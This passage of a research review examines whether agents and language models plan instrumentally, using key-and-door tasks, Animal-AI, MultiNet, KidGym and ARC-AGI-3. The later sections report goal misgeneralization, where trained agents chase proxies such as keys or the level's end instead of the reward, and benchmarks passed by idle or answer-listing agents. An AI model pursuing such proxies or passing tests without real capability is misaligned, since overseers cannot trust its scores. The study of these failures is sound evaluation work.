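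Its result on amounts is a reason not to credit the trained agents with counting. A larger pile of food fills more of the picture, so steering towards the side with more colour will often find it. The best entrant passed exactly half of these tests, and an agent that picked one of two sides at random would also be right half the time.

The rule scores zero on detours, as expected, because it drives into whatever stands between it and the food. It also passes just one of the 126 tool-use tests. These are the two categories in which an agent must do something other than approach the food, so they are the most relevant to instrumental action. The trained agents also did badly at both, and tool use was their worst category.

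The organisers' results page for the Animal-AI Olympics breaks these categories down further. The top ten teams averaged 100 per cent when food was straight ahead in an empty arena. They averaged 48 per cent with food in a cylinder, 12 per cent on ordinary detours, 13 per cent when they had to push boxes out of the way and 2 per cent when they had to use a block as a tool. The best result on the 90 block tests was ten passes, and the pass rate alone doesn't show whether these came from some skill with blocks or a few lucky collisions.

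The winning agent, Trrrrr, had received a small extra reward during training for moving upwards, so that it would seek out ramps. This helps when the food is at the top, but it also draws the agent to ramps that lead nowhere useful. In a later test, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp while the food lay in a hole. An agent that is simply drawn to keys would likewise go to a useless key.

### Children in the same arena

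In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 competition agents. They left out children and agents that failed half of the four simplest tasks. The children watched a two-minute video, practised the controls and then had twice as long as the agents for each task.

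On average the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent, but the gap depended heavily on the kind of task. In random pairings of one agent and one child, with ties counted as half a win, the agent wins 35 per cent of the time at retrieving food in the open and 43 per cent at choosing between visible rewards. The difference between agents and children was not statistically reliable on either task. With fixed obstacles in the way, the agent wins only 3 per cent of the time.

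The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, both ranked at the 22nd percentile of the children overall. When food was behind a transparent barrier, both drove into the barrier and kept pushing. Many animals make the same mistake, apparently because they lack self-restraint, but these agents may never have learned that a transparent object can block them.

Voudouris and colleagues also compared similar tasks to look for signs that agents were using shortcuts. In two of the tasks, a V-shaped fence stood between the agent and the food. The agent Trrrrr succeeded when it started outside the fence, facing the point of the V with the food inside, but failed when it started inside with the food beyond the point. The researchers say this change in position is irrelevant to an agent that can make detours, and suggest that the agents were using shortcuts.

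The conclusion is plausible, but the change matters more than they acknowledge. An agent that pushes straight ahead against the outside of a V may slide along one arm and around the end, but the inside of a V will trap it. Going straight for the food could therefore succeed in the first scene and fail in the second, which supports the suspicion of a shortcut but also makes the second scene harder. Their statistics are less helpful, because they compared each fence task with an older detour task and found a reliable difference for one (p = .031) but not for the other (p = .054). These two results are too close to show that the fence tasks differed from each other.

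The children's results also show how much scores on an actor test depend on the actions its controls allow. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, but most did badly when they had to drag food out of a red zone with a hook-shaped block. Human infants can pull in an object on a string at about 42 weeks, but the arena has no action for pulling, and the block is too large to see all at once. Players have to reverse into the block or turn their backs on the food and push. A low score on this task is therefore poor evidence that an eight-year-old, or a trained agent, doesn't understand hooks.

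### A rule, a random walker and two learners

Chance performance is hard to calculate in an arena like this, so Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, measured it with an agent that picks one of the nine actions at random, repeats it for about five steps and picks again. They also wrote a better steering rule. An agent following it casts 45 rays across the front 60 degrees of its view to detect objects and their distances, and heads for food. When it gets stuck, it moves forward while turning left or right at random until it is free.

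They compared these two agents with two that learned from reward. PPO adjusts its behaviour directly in response to reward, while Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict how the world will change. Both learners trained for 25 million steps on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, and then all four agents took all 900 tests. Unlike the 2019 entrants, the learners had therefore seen a third of the tests during training.

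Out of 64 agents, including those from the competition, Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th, the steering rule 27th, the random agent 60th and PPO 61st. Compared with the random agent, Dreamer-v3 had about 6.5 times the odds of passing a test and the steering rule 6.2 times, while the two best competition agents had 22 times the odds and children 47 times. PPO's performance did not differ reliably from chance.

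A few lines of code thus did about as well as an advanced learning method that had practised on versions of the test. Training can still help, since ironbar did far better than either after 20 million steps in arenas its developer had designed. But a trained agent's score is hard to interpret without the scores of a rule and a random agent for comparison. If Voudouris and colleagues had reported only PPO's passes, a reader might have taken them for a small amount of learned skill.

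Two simpler experiments show when the rule is good enough. In the first, the agent has to quickly collect ten pieces of food that fall from a tree. The rule and Dreamer-v3 did about equally well, and much better than chance. In the second, which is the arena's nearest equivalent to fetching a key, the agent must press a button to make food appear and then go to the food.

The rule is programmed to approach buttons, but its rays cannot detect which side of the button to press, and it did not reliably outperform the random agent. PPO never learned the task from scratch. Dreamer-v3 did, and it improved further after training that started it directly in front of the button and then gradually farther away. This is good evidence that Dreamer-v3 learned to press the button for food, at least as a routine. However, every episode required pressing the button, so an agent that pressed every button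 it saw would have done just as well.

### Language models at the controls

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (*A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, 2024) gave the children's 40 tasks to three language models that could read images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models wrote short scripts, such as "turn 90 degrees, go forward 10 units", and received a new picture after each one. Each model tried each task three times.

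The models passed some of the food retrieval and simple preference tests, but had only scattered successes on the later tests. They never outperformed the ten best competition agents, and the children did clearly better. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no notable difference overall.

The controls probably account for part of this. A model that turned 180 degrees in one script saw nothing on the way and could miss food to its side. Models also often narrowly missed the food and had to come back for it, and they had at most 30 scripts per episode. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge these limits but did not test a steering rule under them. If such a rule had also failed with 30 scripts, the controls would have been the likely cause. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the 2024 scores are weak evidence of what a current model would do in the arena.

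### Four policies in four scenes

None of these studies tests the same simple policies in scenes that differ only in what stands in the way. Consider four hypothetical scenes, each with a key away from the direct path to the goal. In the first, nothing blocks the goal. In the second, a barrier crosses the direct path but has a gap at one end. In the third, the goal is in a closed room behind a locked door. In the fourth, the path to the goal is open, and a locked door leads to an empty side room.

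The first policy walks straight at the goal. The second does the same until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until the way to the goal is clear. The third collects every item and tries every door before heading to the goal, going around any walls. The fourth works out the shortest route and fetches the key only if that route needs it.

| Policy | Open path | Barrier with a gap | Locked door | Locked door off the route | Goals reached |
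|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the goal | reaches it | stuck at the barrier | stuck at the door | reaches it | 2 of 4 |
| Follow the wall | reaches it | reaches it, perhaps the long way round | circles the room | reaches it | 3 of 4 |
| Pick up every item and try every door | reaches it with a useless key | reaches it with a useless key | reaches it | reaches it after opening a useless door | 4 of 4 |
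| Plan | reaches it | reaches it by the shorter way | fetches the key and reaches it | ignores the key and reaches it | 4 of 4 |

The barrier with a gap distinguishes between the first two policies, but only the locked door distinguishes wall following from planning. Nothing in the last column distinguishes planning from picking up everything, although the collecting policy uses no information about what a key is for.

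A collector with enough time also passes the standard MiniGrid key tasks, which always require the key. Adding more keys does little to prevent this, because a key of the wrong colour adds only a detour. *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents* (2023) describes a version of *Key Corridor* in which some keys are defective and only the written instructions reveal which rooms to avoid. A collector that ignores the instructions could try a defective key and, when it fails, move on to the next.

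The test therefore has to penalize fetching a useless key. The obvious way is to deduct points for time, but the pass mark has to be set with care. Suppose that food is worth 1 point, the time limit is 100 steps, and each step deducts 0.01. The direct walk takes 10 steps, and any route that includes the key and the door takes 30. When the door is in the way, the planner and the collector both score 0.70. When the door is off the route, the planner scores 0.90 and the collector 0.70. Any single pass mark low enough for the planner to pass both scenes also lets the collector pass both. With a separate pass mark of 0.80 for the scene with the useless door, the collector fails that scene and the planner still passes.

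That mark would also fail a planner that took 25 steps because it steered badly. Voudouris and colleagues noted this problem in their study of children in the arena, where strict time limits can give slow, careful movement the same low score as fast, aimless movement. A fixed penalty for picking up a key avoids the problem. The penalty has to apply in both scenes, so that they still differ only in whether the key is needed, and it has to be smaller than the value of the goal. The planner is then penalized once and the collector twice. An even simpler option is to record whether the agent picked up the key and report this next to its success rate.

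Even so, an agent could pass all four scenes without planning, if it could follow walls and used the rule "fetch the key if a door lies on the straight line to the goal". This agent would fetch the key unnecessarily in a fifth scene, where the straight line runs through a locked door but there is an open gap beside it.

### Passing by doing nothing

The same problem affects tests of agents that do office work or write software. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined a number of these tests in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and drew up a checklist for building better ones. Their best-known example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests. An agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent on its airline tasks, more than the 35 per cent scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

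Some of these customers ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing gets the same credit for this outcome as an agent that understands the rules. Similarly, the policy in the table that heads straight for the goal gets credit for ignoring the key when the door is off the route, even though it ignores all keys.

According to the paper's slides, an agent could also pass τ-bench by doing the opposite and listing every possible answer, much as the collector passes by trying every door. Zhu and colleagues found implementation flaws in more than half of the benchmarks they examined, and they say such flaws can make estimates of an agent's performance wrong by up to 100 per cent in relative terms.

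Daniel Kang, one of the paper's authors, writes in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that a task should be "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". No finite set of scenes can guarantee this, because someone may always think of another rule. But running an idle agent, a random one and the two or three most obvious rules takes little effort, and it would have exposed the airline problem before anyone published a score. For key tasks, those rules should include the collector.

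### Is a rule that works a kind of competence?

One can object that it seems arbitrary to withhold credit from an agent that reliably gets what it is after just because its method is simple. An animal that heads for food and turns aside when it gets stuck will eat. In an open arena, going straight to the food is the best policy, and a planner would arrive at the same path after more computation. People don't plan most of their trips either.

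The objection is right about the task in hand. A steering rule is enough for a warehouse robot that only ever crosses open floors. But these tests are meant to predict what an agent will do in scenes the tester did not include, so the agent's method matters. The steering rule passed 72.5 per cent of the Y-shaped mazes and none of the detours. A tester who knew the rule could have predicted both results, but could not have predicted the detour failures from the maze score alone.

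The rule a trained agent follows is usually unknown, so testers have to change the scene and see which behaviors persist. For example, Beyret and colleagues trained one PPO agent on mazes of two by two rooms and another on arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls, then tested both on four kinds of maze.

| Training | 2 × 2 rooms | 3 × 3 rooms | Irregular | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
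| 2 × 2 mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Random walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

The specialist's lead shrinks from 35 points to 2 on the circular maze, so its 99 per cent score reflected a good deal of familiarity with one layout as well as some skill at finding a way through walls. However, the agent with broader training did not navigate any of the four mazes better, so the experiment is stronger evidence against trusting the specialist's score than for varied training.

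Beyret and colleagues also report no random agent and no wall follower, the controls that would help most, so it is unclear whether 41 per cent on a circular maze is better than a simple rule would score. Following a wall works in mazes of many shapes, as long as the walls connect in the right way, so an agent could pass a series of new mazes without planning.

Success in new layouts only partly answers the objection, because some simple rules also transfer very well. Changing what the key does is a more revealing test. If the key no longer opens the door and the agent has had a chance to learn this, an agent that simply collects keys will still pick it up, while one that used keys only to open the door has no reason to.

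## Language models faced with keys, doors and switches

Language models are trained on text that describes what keys are for. A model that fetches a key to open a door may be recalling this, so its success is weak evidence that it could work out how to use an unfamiliar object. A test can separate these abilities by including an object whose use the model has to work out.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, a preview from November 2026, tests vision-language models in a set of mazes called MultiNet v2.0. Keys open doors, and switches open gates. The model sees the whole maze from above and has six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle and done. Its instructions give the goal but don't explain the objects.

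The agent has to stand on a key's cell to pick it up, and can then toggle the matching door from the next cell. To use a switch, the agent has to stand on it and toggle once, which opens a gate elsewhere in the maze. A key has the same colour as its door, which is a clue that they go together, but a switch is a circle on the floor, and nothing in the picture links it to its gate.

### Mazes made of separate parts

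The designers can add, change or remove a mechanism while the pictures, actions and scoring stay the same. Besides keys and switches, a maze can contain decoys (a wrong key, a switch that does nothing or a dead end) and mechanisms that must be used in a set order, such as a switch behind a locked door.

A program finds the shortest solution by breadth-first search. It lists every situation the agent could reach with one action, then with two, and so on until it reaches the goal. A situation includes the agent's position and direction, what it is carrying, and which doors and gates are open, because standing at a door with the key differs from standing there without it. The calculation is still small, since a 14-by-14 maze has at most 196 × 4 = 784 combinations of position and direction. Adding one key (taken or not) and one door (open or closed) raises this to at most 3,136.

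The same search finds the number of remaining actions used in the progress score from the first section. The designers also calculated a version that counts only the cells between the agent and the goal. That version would give the agent stuck at the barrier in the corridor example a score of 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 instead of −0.25, so they reported only the version that counts actions.

Before using a maze, the designers ran a program that flags any mechanism the maze can be solved without. This rules out the problem that the Baby Intuitions Benchmark had, where a rule that ignored keys could earn a high average. But if either of two keys would open a route to the goal, the program would flag both, even though the agent needs one of them.

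The check does not guard against the opposite rule, "always fetch the key". It ensures that working keys are necessary, so an agent that collects every key it sees wastes effort only on decoys. Such an agent could still do well, because another check ensures that no single decoy can make a maze unsolvable, and the agent may take up to three times as many actions as the shortest solution. The missing test would leave the door open in an otherwise identical maze and check whether the model still goes for the key. This would be easy to build because the mechanisms are separate.

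### No solutions with a switch

The designers gave five models the same 50 mazes, of which 15 had no switch and 35 had a switch and a gate. The table also shows each model's average progress on the mazes it failed to solve, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Solved without a switch (of 15) | Solved with a switch (of 35) | Progress, all mazes | Progress, unsolved mazes | Forward moves into a wall |
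|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 52% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 51% |

All 175 attempts at mazes with a switch failed. The models did better in mazes with keys and doors, which accounted for four of the six successes by the three older models. In one of those four successes, Kimi K2.6 used two keys and two doors in the right order.

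Maze length does not explain the difference for the newer models. The three older models solved no maze that needed more than 45 actions, but Astra and Opus 5.5 solved several that needed 77 to 89. In mazes of equal length, the older models made 0.07 to 0.22 less progress when there was a switch and gate, while Opus 5.5 made 0.38 less and Astra 0.57 less. The gap was larger for the better models because the older ones often got stuck before a switch could matter.

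In 38 of the older models' 105 attempts at these mazes, the agent stood on a working switch, where a single toggle would have opened the gate. Yet of the models' 132 toggles, only 2 flipped a switch, while 15 opened doors and 115 did nothing. The MultiNet paper describes these toggle counts once as covering the switch mazes and once as covering all 150 attempts. The second description must be right, because the models also opened doors in mazes that had no switches.

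A simple program that pressed toggle on every cell it entered would have done better at this step, because it would flip every switch it walked over. It might run out of actions in a large maze, but it would probably solve some of the smaller ones without understanding anything about gates. The designers tested neither such a program nor a random agent, so the zeros in the table lack the baseline comparison that was so useful in the Animal-AI arena.

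### Old conventions in a new maze

The errors of the two newer models follow a pattern. Opus 5.5 tried to pick up a key from the next cell 570 times and from the key's own cell only 7 times. The 570 attempts would have been correct in standard MiniGrid, on which MultiNet builds, because an agent there picks up whatever is in the cell in front of it. All eight of Opus 5.5's failures in mazes without a switch ended with the model repeating this mistake.

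Astra used keys well enough to solve 11 of those 15 mazes, but it treated switches as items and tried to pick them up 63 times. It also toggled gates 66 times to no effect, as if they were doors, and never toggled a switch while standing on it. Opus 5.5 made the same mistakes, trying to pick up switches 108 times and toggling gates 199 times to no effect.

This resembles habit in animals, where a response continues after it has stopped producing the reward. But a model that wanted the key and wrongly believed it could pick the key up from the next cell would at first act the same way. After a few failures, that model should revise its belief and stop trying. Opus 5.5 rarely stopped, which favours habit.

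However, the test gave the model little information about how often it had failed. Each request contained only the current picture, the last three steps, the starting position and a written list of the mechanism events so far. Failed attempts apparently did not add to this list, since 472 of the 2,599 requests to Opus 5.5 were identical to the previous one. A request could therefore show that an action had just failed three times, but not that it had failed thirty times. Most people would try something else after three failures, so the short memory only partly excuses the model's repetition.

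Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, wrote a median of 234 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning after a move that changed nothing, and 579 after a move that made progress. One would expect an agent trying to learn how an object works to reason more after a move that changed nothing.

An agent could also reach for a key from the wrong cell because it misjudges its own position. This seems unlikely to be the main problem for Opus 5.5, since it walked into a wall on only 2 per cent of its forward moves. An agent might also be confused by having to stand on a switch to use it, when it uses a door from the next cell. Changing that rule would have helped Opus 5.5 very little, because it also chose the wrong action and aimed only one toggle at a switch from any position.

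### How much depends on the pictures

The near-zero scores come from the hardest version of the test. Before choosing it, the designers tried 12 versions on 15 other mazes with the three older models, for 45 attempts per version. The models solved 27 of the 45 when they received a text description of the current state along with the picture, but only 5 when they received the picture alone. The designers chose pictures alone because they wanted the models to work out what each action had done by comparing successive pictures.

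That choice tests two abilities at once, because a model could fail either to see that a gate has opened or to connect the opening with the switch. The text version also raises a doubt about the main result. If switches had been as common in the 15 practice mazes as in the 50 test mazes, about 31 of the 45 attempts would have needed one, and the models could not have solved 27 without flipping some. The preview doesn't report how many of the practice mazes had switches. Either switches were less common in those mazes, or models that failed with every switch in pictures could use them with the help of text.

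Another result from the practice mazes fits poorly with the idea that the models' main difficulty was discovering what objects do. When the instructions explained every mechanism, the models solved 25 mazes, two fewer than without the explanation. The practice mazes may have contained too few switches for the explanation to matter, so running the 35 switch mazes with the rules explained would be a more direct test.

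The designers acknowledge that they based their conclusion about unfamiliar objects on only one object, the switch, so the result could be due to how they drew it. They also tested no people. Someone who had never seen the maze would probably step on the circle and press each button in turn, but nobody has measured how quickly they would do so. The designers plan to add a text-only version of the same mazes, to separate seeing from planning, and new mechanisms that look different.

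### Choosing from a menu

The key tasks in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) remove most of these difficulties. The paper's benchmark, KidGym, has 12 picture-based tasks loosely modelled on an intelligence test for young children. In three of them, the agent must reach a diamond behind one, two or three locked doors. At each step the model chooses from a shuffled menu with entries such as "obtain item with label 2", and the agent walks there automatically.

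The instructions state that a key opens a door of the same colour and that the agent must pick up the key first. The menu also makes the task easier, because the option to unlock a door appears only when the agent has a key. In the published example with one door, the model chooses between two options, then between two more, and then has only one option. Choosing at random solves 38 per cent of the one-door mazes.

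A success rate therefore has to be compared with the random one. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved in the ordinary version and in a harder one, Decode Maze, where a panel shows which colour of key opens which colour of door.

| | Maze, 1 door | 2 doors | 3 doors | Decode Maze, 1 door | 2 doors | 3 doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 43 | 11 | 95 | 47 | 24 |
| o3 | 87 | 42 | 27 | 90 | 47 | 17 |
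| GPT-4o | 33 | 19 | 0 | 58 | 14 | 0 |
| Random choice | 38 | 16 | 12 | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| People aged 20 to 25 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5 almost always solved a maze with one door, but with three doors it did no better than random choice. The menu and instructions already described what keys do, so its difficulty was putting the steps in the right order. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may not have the same difficulty with three doors.

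Scores also depended heavily on how the models were asked. The scores in the table come from prompts that requested an immediate answer. When Ye and colleagues asked o3 to reason step by step first, its score with three doors rose from 27 to 73 per cent. They write that o3 showed no substantial difference between the two methods, which may be true of most tasks but is clearly wrong for this one.

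Decode Maze gives the model an unfamiliar rule to read, which MultiNet does not. A blue key might open a yellow door, for example, although keys and doors usually match in colour. With one and two doors, GPT-5 and o3 did about as well under the unfamiliar rule as they did with ordinary keys. They could evidently apply a strange rule once they had it, which supports the view that MultiNet's switches were hard because the models had to find the rule themselves. The comparison is loose, because the models and the controls differ.

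KidGym counts a maze as solved only if the model uses the best solution, so it can penalise a model that collects keys it doesn't need. The published Decode Maze example contains an item that the solution never uses. But every maze has at least one door in the way, so none tests whether the model would leave all the keys alone if the path were open.

### Watching someone else play first

*V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations to teach models how to play games. It has 342 tasks in 37 games, including MiniGrid worlds and Heist, a maze game with coloured keys and locks. Before each task, the model sees one to four short clips of a person playing, with a caption naming the action for each picture. Written instructions cover only what the clips cannot show, such as hidden scoring rules. The model then plays from its own starting position.

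The best of 19 models, Seed-2.1-Pro, scored 54.4 out of 100, compared with 83.6 for people and 14.0 for random play. On mazes, the model scored 64.4, people 92.1 and random play 7.9. The games in the test include fast ones such as Seaquest and Flappy Bird, so the overall score measures far more than tool use.

If a demonstration shows a player taking a key and then opening a door, a model can copy that order without having learned why the key came first. Varying the starting position stops the model from succeeding by copying the exact moves, but "key, then door" still works from every position. A demonstration in which the player walks past a useless key would be more informative, because copying the usual routine would then be a mistake.

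The clips helped only modestly when Fan and colleagues ran four models with and without them. Seed-2.0-Lite gained 7.1 points, Gemini-3.6-Flash gained 4.7 and a Qwen model gained 1.8, while Gemini-3-Flash lost 1.6. When the models also received detailed written rules, the clips made almost no difference.

To see what the models had taken from the clips, Fan and colleagues had another language model assess their play and checked a sample of its judgments by hand. They counted knowing that a key opens a door as a rule, and knowing when to go for the key as a strategy. Seed-2.1-Pro used the rules it had seen in 77.3 per cent of cases but the strategies in only 31.7 per cent. It may have already known the rules, so the judgments do not show that it learned them from the clips.

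Demonstration clips could even do harm in Heist and a game with several connected rooms, where models that had seen one were more likely to misidentify a failed action as successful. Models without a demonstration identified failures more reliably and changed what they did. The clip may have led models to predict that the same events would happen again and to rely less on the current image, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

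### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of 135 small games, played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells with no explanation, menu of solutions or demonstration. The player can use up to five buttons, undo a move and select a cell, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers banned recognisable pictures, giving keys as an example, so every mechanism is more like MultiNet's switch than its key.

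Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it on their first attempt. The claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the games means that every game met this standard, not that an average person finishes them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical person among those who finished a level needed h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

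S = (h/a)²,

with a cap for models that beat the human figure. Suppose that a person needs 20 actions and a model makes a useless detour of 10. Its score falls to (20/30)² = 0.44. This is a much heavier penalty for pointless steps than in MiniGrid or the Animal-AI arena, so a model that tried every object before heading for the goal would get little credit even if it always won.

The same formula gives blind search very little credit. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, and a level finished at that limit scores at most 1/25, or 4 per cent. It also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure they could not get past the easy opening levels.

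Search looked promising at first. StochasticGoose, a small network from the company Tufa Labs, won a preview competition in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58 per cent. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture. Blind Squirrel, which came second with 6.71 per cent, built a map of the pictures it had seen and the actions that led from one to another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both explored as widely as they could to try to hit a winning combination by chance.

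When the full test appeared in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. This can't be compared directly with the score for simple search, which was 25 times higher, because the competition used only three hidden games, the models faced a different set of 55, and the foundation had used the preview to revise the test's design. But the two programs show that an agent could make progress in the early games by looking for actions that had an effect, without knowing what they were for.

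### From under 1 per cent to nearly 100

Language models then improved quickly. The best verified score in July was 7.78 per cent, by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues). The later figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports the results the foundation released on 4 December.

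| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that passes pictures to the model and stores information between requests. The standard harness stores notes the model selects, while the other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 to 62.7 as its reasoning effort increased. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 98 at every effort setting from medium up.

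*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only half right. The harness added 37 points to Astra's score, but with the standard set-up Astra still scored eight times as much as the best model had two months earlier. Preserving a model's reasoning also gives it no information about the games. It lets the model remember what it has already found out, which a human player can do without special equipment.

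Other harnesses give the model more help. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan its moves. On the easier public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent alone and 95.35 per cent with this harness, though the second figure counts the better of two attempts at any game where the first went badly. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent.

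Scores on the public games call for particular caution because anyone can study those games in advance. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying recorded human moves. A harness can also suit some games and not others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another.

A model that writes the rules down and plans with them is doing means-end reasoning in much the same sense as HBToM, the planner that did so well on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, but it has to find the rules by playing. ARC Prize observed that Astra did something similar unprompted, describing each game in logical rules and its own shorthand. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

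The competition for programs that run offline on limited hardware supports the same conclusion. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open language model, that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. It tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file whether the guess was right. Unlike StochasticGoose, it has no trained component that decides where to explore. Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal, nearly six times its winning score in the preview.

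These results suggest that current models can discover what an unfamiliar object does. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of dozens of unexplained games in ARC-AGI-3 but never worked a switch in MultiNet, most likely because of differences between the tests. MultiNet showed Astra pictures, whereas ARC-AGI-3 gives a model the colour of every cell as a number. MultiNet also erased the model's reasoning after every action and stopped an attempt after 30 steps without any change.

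Familiarity with MiniGrid may have been a handicap. MultiNet looks like MiniGrid and has actions called "pick up" and "toggle", which encourages a model to do what works in MiniGrid. An abstract game with numbered buttons has no such conventions, so the model has to experiment from the start. Testing Astra on the switch mazes with its reasoning preserved, and then again with the actions renamed, would show how much each difference matters.

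## Changing the task and looking inside the network

An agent that reliably fetches a key and opens a door may be trying to reach what lies behind the door, or it may only have learned to go after keys. More successes on the same task cannot show which explanation is right. An experimenter can learn more by changing the task after training so that the key is no longer useful, or by measuring and altering the network's internal activity.

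### More keys than chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment that changes the task, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They based it on a suggestion Matthew Barnett made in 2019. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens and uses up a key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

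The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The rules and the reward stayed the same.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and left chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys it collected. They plot the average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes, but that gap also depends on how many chests the agent could open in each kind of maze.

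They describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This worked well in training because keys were scarce and chests were plentiful. They suggest the agent may have learned this behavior because picking up keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

The result shows that the agent doesn't fetch only the keys it needs. It is weaker evidence that the agent values keys for themselves, since an agent that automatically approaches anything shaped like a key would behave the same way. That reflex explains the trips towards the inventory display at least as well as a desire for keys does.

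Another experiment in the same paper shows how hard it can be to say what such an agent values. The agents have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. They were trained on CoinRun, a running game, with the coin always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the spot its critic rated highest. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. In the key mazes, researchers could check whether the critic's estimate rises when the agent picks up a key that no chest needs.

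### How much contrary experience an agent needs

If the agent collects useless keys because it never met any in training, the obvious remedy is to include some. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the task to find out how many are needed. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their unusual ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of maze, so the rewards are easier to compare than in the original experiment.

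With standard training, agents kept putting keys first until about 10 per cent of the training mazes were of the unusual kind. Other tasks needed far fewer counterexamples. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

Counterexamples may have no effect if they are rare. Suppose an agent that collects every key loses no reward in ordinary mazes and 0.4 of the maximum reward in unusual ones. If 1 per cent of the mazes are unusual, it loses an average of 0.004 of the maximum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the habit in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

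The penalty for collecting spare keys can also be small in every maze. In the original experiment, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 0.1 per cent. If collecting spare keys delayed the last chest by 50 steps, the chest would still be worth 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, of its value.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training agents mostly on the mazes where they had the most to gain. They measured this by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent actually gets:

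G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is the maze, π is the agent's way of acting, V is the average reward it earns, and the maximum is over all ways of acting. When a program calculated the best possible reward exactly, the most flexible version of this method was robust even when only 1 maze in 100,000 was of the unusual kind.

Such a program is rarely available, so they also estimated the best possible reward in a maze from the highest reward the agent had earned there. With this estimate, the same method did worse on the key mazes than standard training. An agent that focuses on collecting keys seldom opens many chests where chests are rare, so its highest reward there stays low and the maze appears to offer little room for improvement.

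Shields can take the place of keys in these tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues describe agents that collect apples in a world with monsters. A shield destroys the next monster that runs into the agent, and is useless once the monsters are gone. When tested in longer episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because those agents had experienced a world without monsters.

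### A language model and a useless key

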